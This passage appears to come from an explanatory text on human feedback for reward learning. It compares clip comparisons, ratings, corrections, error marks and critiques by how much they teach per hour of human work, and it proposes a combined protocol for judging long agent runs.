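Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds, and people took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so comparing whole trajectories must have taken more than ten times as long per pair. The earlier tasks were also much simpler, so although people compared clips faster, we can't tell from these figures how much more the clips taught.

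In the simulated robot tasks, the researchers also cut the clips to single frames, using 700 comparisons from a simulated judge. Performance changed greatly, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. With human raters, single frames would have saved almost no time, because people needed a while to understand what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more useful to the learner per clip but less useful per frame.

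Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length. Up to that length, extra footage adds little judging time. Beyond it, doubling the clip's length doubles the judging time, but the answer still carries at most 1 bit.

The right clip length depends on the task. In the video game Qbert, agents trained on people's comparisons of clips never got past the first level, while agents trained on simulated comparisons eventually did almost as well as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game confused people. Simulated comparisons can't reveal this problem, because they are computed from the total reward in each clip, whether or not the clip makes sense to a person.

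Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 small grid worlds, again with simulated preferences. Longer segments more often led to a nearly optimal policy when the simulated judge added up rewards, but length made little difference when it judged by regret. One possible reason is that longer segments more often reach the end of the task, which helps to reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Regret comparisons reveal that constant at any length.

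Knox and colleagues describe a trade-off: longer segments cover more situations but make it harder to tell which step mattered. Their experiment used the same number of comparisons for every segment length, so a judge of 20-step segments saw 20 times as much behaviour as a judge of single steps. With equal viewing time, the longer segments might have done worse than the shorter ones.

Assmus and colleagues did hold viewing time constant, by fixing the total number of steps that the rater sees, N. Their rater adds the rewards in a segment to a rough guess about how the agent will carry on. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

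$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here L is the length of a segment, γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest possible error in the rater's guess. The first term grows with L because fewer segments fit in the same viewing time, which makes their average noisier. The second term shrinks as L grows because the guess is about a later point, which is discounted more heavily. The table shows an example with N = 10,000, γ = 0.9, ν = 3 and δ = 0.05.

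| Steps per segment | Error from having few segments | Error from the rater's guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 28 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

A segment length of 28 is best here. With four times the viewing time, the best length rises to 36, because the learner still gets enough segments when each one is longer.

Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated running robot. They tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, and the best length rose with the budget. In a second experiment, they trained a language model to write less toxic text, using comparisons of either single sentences or complete passages, with about the same total amount to read. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens, the sentence-based method reduced toxicity sooner, while two passage-based methods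 took longer. The methods differed in other ways too, so segment length may not explain the whole gap.

These simulated raters judged long segments as accurately as short ones. People who judge by peaks and endings might judge long segments less accurately, which would favour shorter ones. But the budget leaves out the time people need to understand each new clip, and counting that time would favour longer segments.

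### Each answer as a choice from a set

To compare different forms of feedback, it helps to describe them in the same terms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each one as a choice from a set of options:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(c')\big)}$$

Here r(c) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for, the sum covers every option c′ in the set, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Switching a robot off is also a choice between two options, since the person could have let it continue. A physical correction is a choice among all the ways to push the robot's arm.

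A choice from many options can reveal more than a choice from two, but the learner has to guess which options the person considered. If the hurried traveller who took the $600 ticket never saw the $450 one, a learner that counts both as options she considered will infer she had some reason to avoid the cheaper one.

Jeon and colleagues also propose feedback in which a person picks the best stretch of a trajectory. The same formula describes picking the worst step if the rewards are negated. With β = 1, a rater would pick the ticket in run A of the business trip 80 percent of the time. In run C, which has four equally bad errors, the rater would pick each one 23 percent of the time. Asking for the worst step therefore works well when one error stands out, but finding all the errors in run C would take several raters.

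A learner can use the formula to work out which question would teach it most. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that demonstrations followed by well-chosen comparisons give at least as much information as the reverse order. This makes sense because a learner can choose comparisons to clarify what the demonstrations left unclear.

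The proof assumes that people choose as the formula predicts, and it measures how much information feedback provides without considering how long the feedback takes to give. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner could easily account for human time when it picks a question. A demonstration that teaches five times as much as a comparison but takes twenty times as long would then be a poor choice.

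### Six types in simulation

The broadest side-by-side experiment used no human raters. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six forms of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving:

- *ratings* of a segment from 1 to 10;
- *comparisons* of two segments;
- *demonstrations* of good behaviour;
- *corrections*, which replace a segment with a better one from the same starting point;
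- *descriptions*, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions;
- *descriptive preferences*, which compare two such groups.

Each reward model learned from 10,000 items of one type of feedback. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, and at least one other type matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Adding errors to the feedback reduced the accuracy of rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than the accuracy of those learned from descriptions. But a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the trained agent performed.

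These results don't show which form of feedback teaches most per hour of human work. At 4 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. If each correction took a minute, 10,000 corrections would take about 167 hours. The simulated corrections came from well-trained agents. The simulated descriptions came from averaging true rewards, which no person can look up. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

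More information per item doesn't guarantee better training either. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tests, a simulated judge gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of saying which of two clips was better. In the robot tasks, reward models learned much less well from these totals than from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

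### What happened with real people

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) measured how long people take to correct translations compared with marking their errors. Ten people, mostly translation students, reviewed English-to-German machine translations of TED talks, marking the wrong words in some sentences and correcting the other sentences. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, or 42 seconds longer on average. Both kinds of feedback improved the translation model by similar amounts. Marking therefore seems to teach more per hour, although the experiment didn't give the two methods equal time.

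The comparison also found that people often edited translations that were already adequate. They left 26 percent of sentences unmarked when they could only mark errors, but left only 0.3 percent unchanged when they could rewrite them. A correction therefore doesn't prove that the original was wrong. People also can't use marks to show that a word is missing or that the order is wrong, just as they can't use step labels to show a missing visa check.

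People were also less consistent when they marked errors than when they corrected them. Kreutzer and colleagues scored each answer by the share of words a person had marked or changed. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. Some of the time saved by marking might therefore have to be spent getting a second person's marks.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning each spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes with an interface that also let them compare groups. The group interface led to the better policy in seven of ten cases. This is weak evidence, because seven or more wins would happen about 17 percent of the time even if the two interfaces were equally good. Comparing groups could save time, because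 preferring every behaviour in a group of three to every behaviour in a group of four gives 12 pairwise comparisons at once.

Slower judgements can also be worth the time. In *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 160 online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, shown either as ordinary text or split into separate claims with similar claims linked. Splitting the text raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority preference, by about 5 percent, but added 18 seconds to each judgement. A rise in accuracy from 65 to 70 percent, for example, would increase the information in each judgement by about 80 percent, from 0.066 to 0.119 bits. Splitting the text would then yield more information per hour if an ordinary judgement took more than about 23 seconds. Shi and colleagues say that their interface doesn't suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, which depend on the text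 as a whole.

Nobody seems to have given people equal hours to correct agents and to rank their runs, then trained agents on the results. For now, a trainer has to combine timings from people with training results from simulated feedback, which can overstate what an hour of human work teaches. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, people's comparisons were usually between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful. Human feedback worked better only for a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

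Differences between real and simulated raters don't always affect training much. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to segments with similar true returns. Yet agents trained on the two kinds of ratings performed almost equally well. Some studies give their raters help that wouldn't be available in practice. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an interface that displayed the true return above each clip so that the study's five volunteers could check it when unsure.

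The gap could be larger for long agent runs, because a person can forget most of a 156-step run but little of a two-second clip. None of these studies of human raters covers runs that long.

### The forms compared

The biases in this table come partly from research on other tasks, such as rating films or judging medical decisions.

| Form | What it tells | What it omits | Typical bias | Measured human cost |
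|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of whole runs | Which run was better overall | Which steps made the difference | Extra weight on the worst and last moments | More than 10 times a clip comparison |
| Comparison of short segments | Which stretch was better | How the run began and ended | Guessing what happens next | 3–5 seconds per pair |
| Overall rating | Roughly how good one run was | Which steps helped or hurt | Standards that shift over time | Not measured here |
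| Step labels | Which steps were right or wrong | Faults that arise across steps | More praise than criticism | 5–20 hours per task, with detailed subgoals |
| First-error or root-cause label | Where the run went wrong | Other errors | Blame that depends on the known ending | 30–40 minutes per long run |
| Intervention | When someone objected | Why, and how serious it was | Late reactions, and trust or distrust of the agent | Constant watching, with a correction about every 2 minutes |
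| Correction | A better alternative | Whether the original was acceptable | Changing what was already fine | About 5 times as long as marking errors |
| Written critique | The fault, and often the reason | Faults the critic didn't mention | Sincere reasons that didn't drive the verdict | Not measured here |

These times come from different tasks, so their ratios would be misleading. The long hours for step labels come from *OSWorld-Pro*, where annotators answered several questions about each step. The figure for interventions is based on 3,585 robot-arm corrections made over 120 hours of supervision. That robot was set up to make mistakes, so supervising a better agent would take more time per correction.

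An expert's hour also costs more than an untrained person's. In their earlier framework for classifying feedback, Metz and colleagues recommend asking scarce experts for highly informative feedback and giving them ways to instruct the agent or describe what they want. For tasks that most people can judge, they suggest that simplicity and low cost may matter more. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the simplest form of feedback, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is quick to give, but a robot needs more of it to learn.

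### Asking several questions about one run

Much of the cost of judging a long run is reading it. Once someone has done that, a few more answers are cheap. If reading a run takes 30 minutes and two extra questions take 2 minutes, the cost rises by about 7 percent. For a run like the business trip, a combined protocol could work like this:

1. The rater reads the traveller's request, then sees the run two steps at a time. After each pair of steps, the rater marks it good or bad, without knowing what comes next.
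2. The rater sees the ending and compares the whole run with another one, but can't change the earlier answers.
3. The rater picks the worst step and writes a sentence saying what was wrong with it and what the agent should have done.

The next table shows the answers from a rater who judges each pair of steps correctly but ranks whole runs by their worst and last steps.

| Answer | Run A | Run B | Run C |
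|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Steps 3–4 | Good | Good | Bad |
| Steps 5–6 | Good | Bad | Good |
| Overall rank | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Worst step | 2 | 6 | One of 1–4 |

Run C has two bad segments and the other runs have one each, yet the rater ranks run C first. A trainer who saw only the overall verdicts would have no reason to doubt that ranking. The conflict is a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is biased. One bad segment can do more harm than two, and steps that look fine separately can clash, as when a flight lands after the hotel's reception has closed. The rater's written comment may show which explanation is right. For example, "She would arrive to a locked door" points to a clash that the trainer couldn't see from either booking alone.

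A learner could train on all three answers by multiplying the probabilities the formula gives them, with a separate β for each type of question, as Jeon and colleagues do. This assumes that the answers are independent given the true reward. But here all three come from one person reading one run. If that person misreads a price, all three answers may be wrong in the same direction, and the learner will count one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

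Researchers have tested some parts of this protocol separately:

- *Judging segments.* People's comparisons of short clips have trained simulated robots and game-playing agents. This protocol asks for good-or-bad labels on sections of a written log, which is a different task.
- *Hiding the ending.* Outcome bias gives a reason to do this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes human labels of agent runs more accurate.
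- *Giving a verdict afterwards.* The small study of continuous film ratings found no significant effect on the overall verdict, but earlier answers might still influence a rater who wants to seem consistent.
- *Commenting on the worst fault.* Comments on the most important shortcoming of a summary have helped to train language models. Those comments covered short texts, not steps in an agent's run.

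The full protocol is untested, and combining types of feedback doesn't always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the reward models from their six simulated types of feedback, the combined model matched the best single type for one running robot. For a two-legged walking robot, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes did worse. Their preliminary tests suggest that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six. A trainer should therefore check that each extra question improves the agent before paying people to answer it thousands of times.
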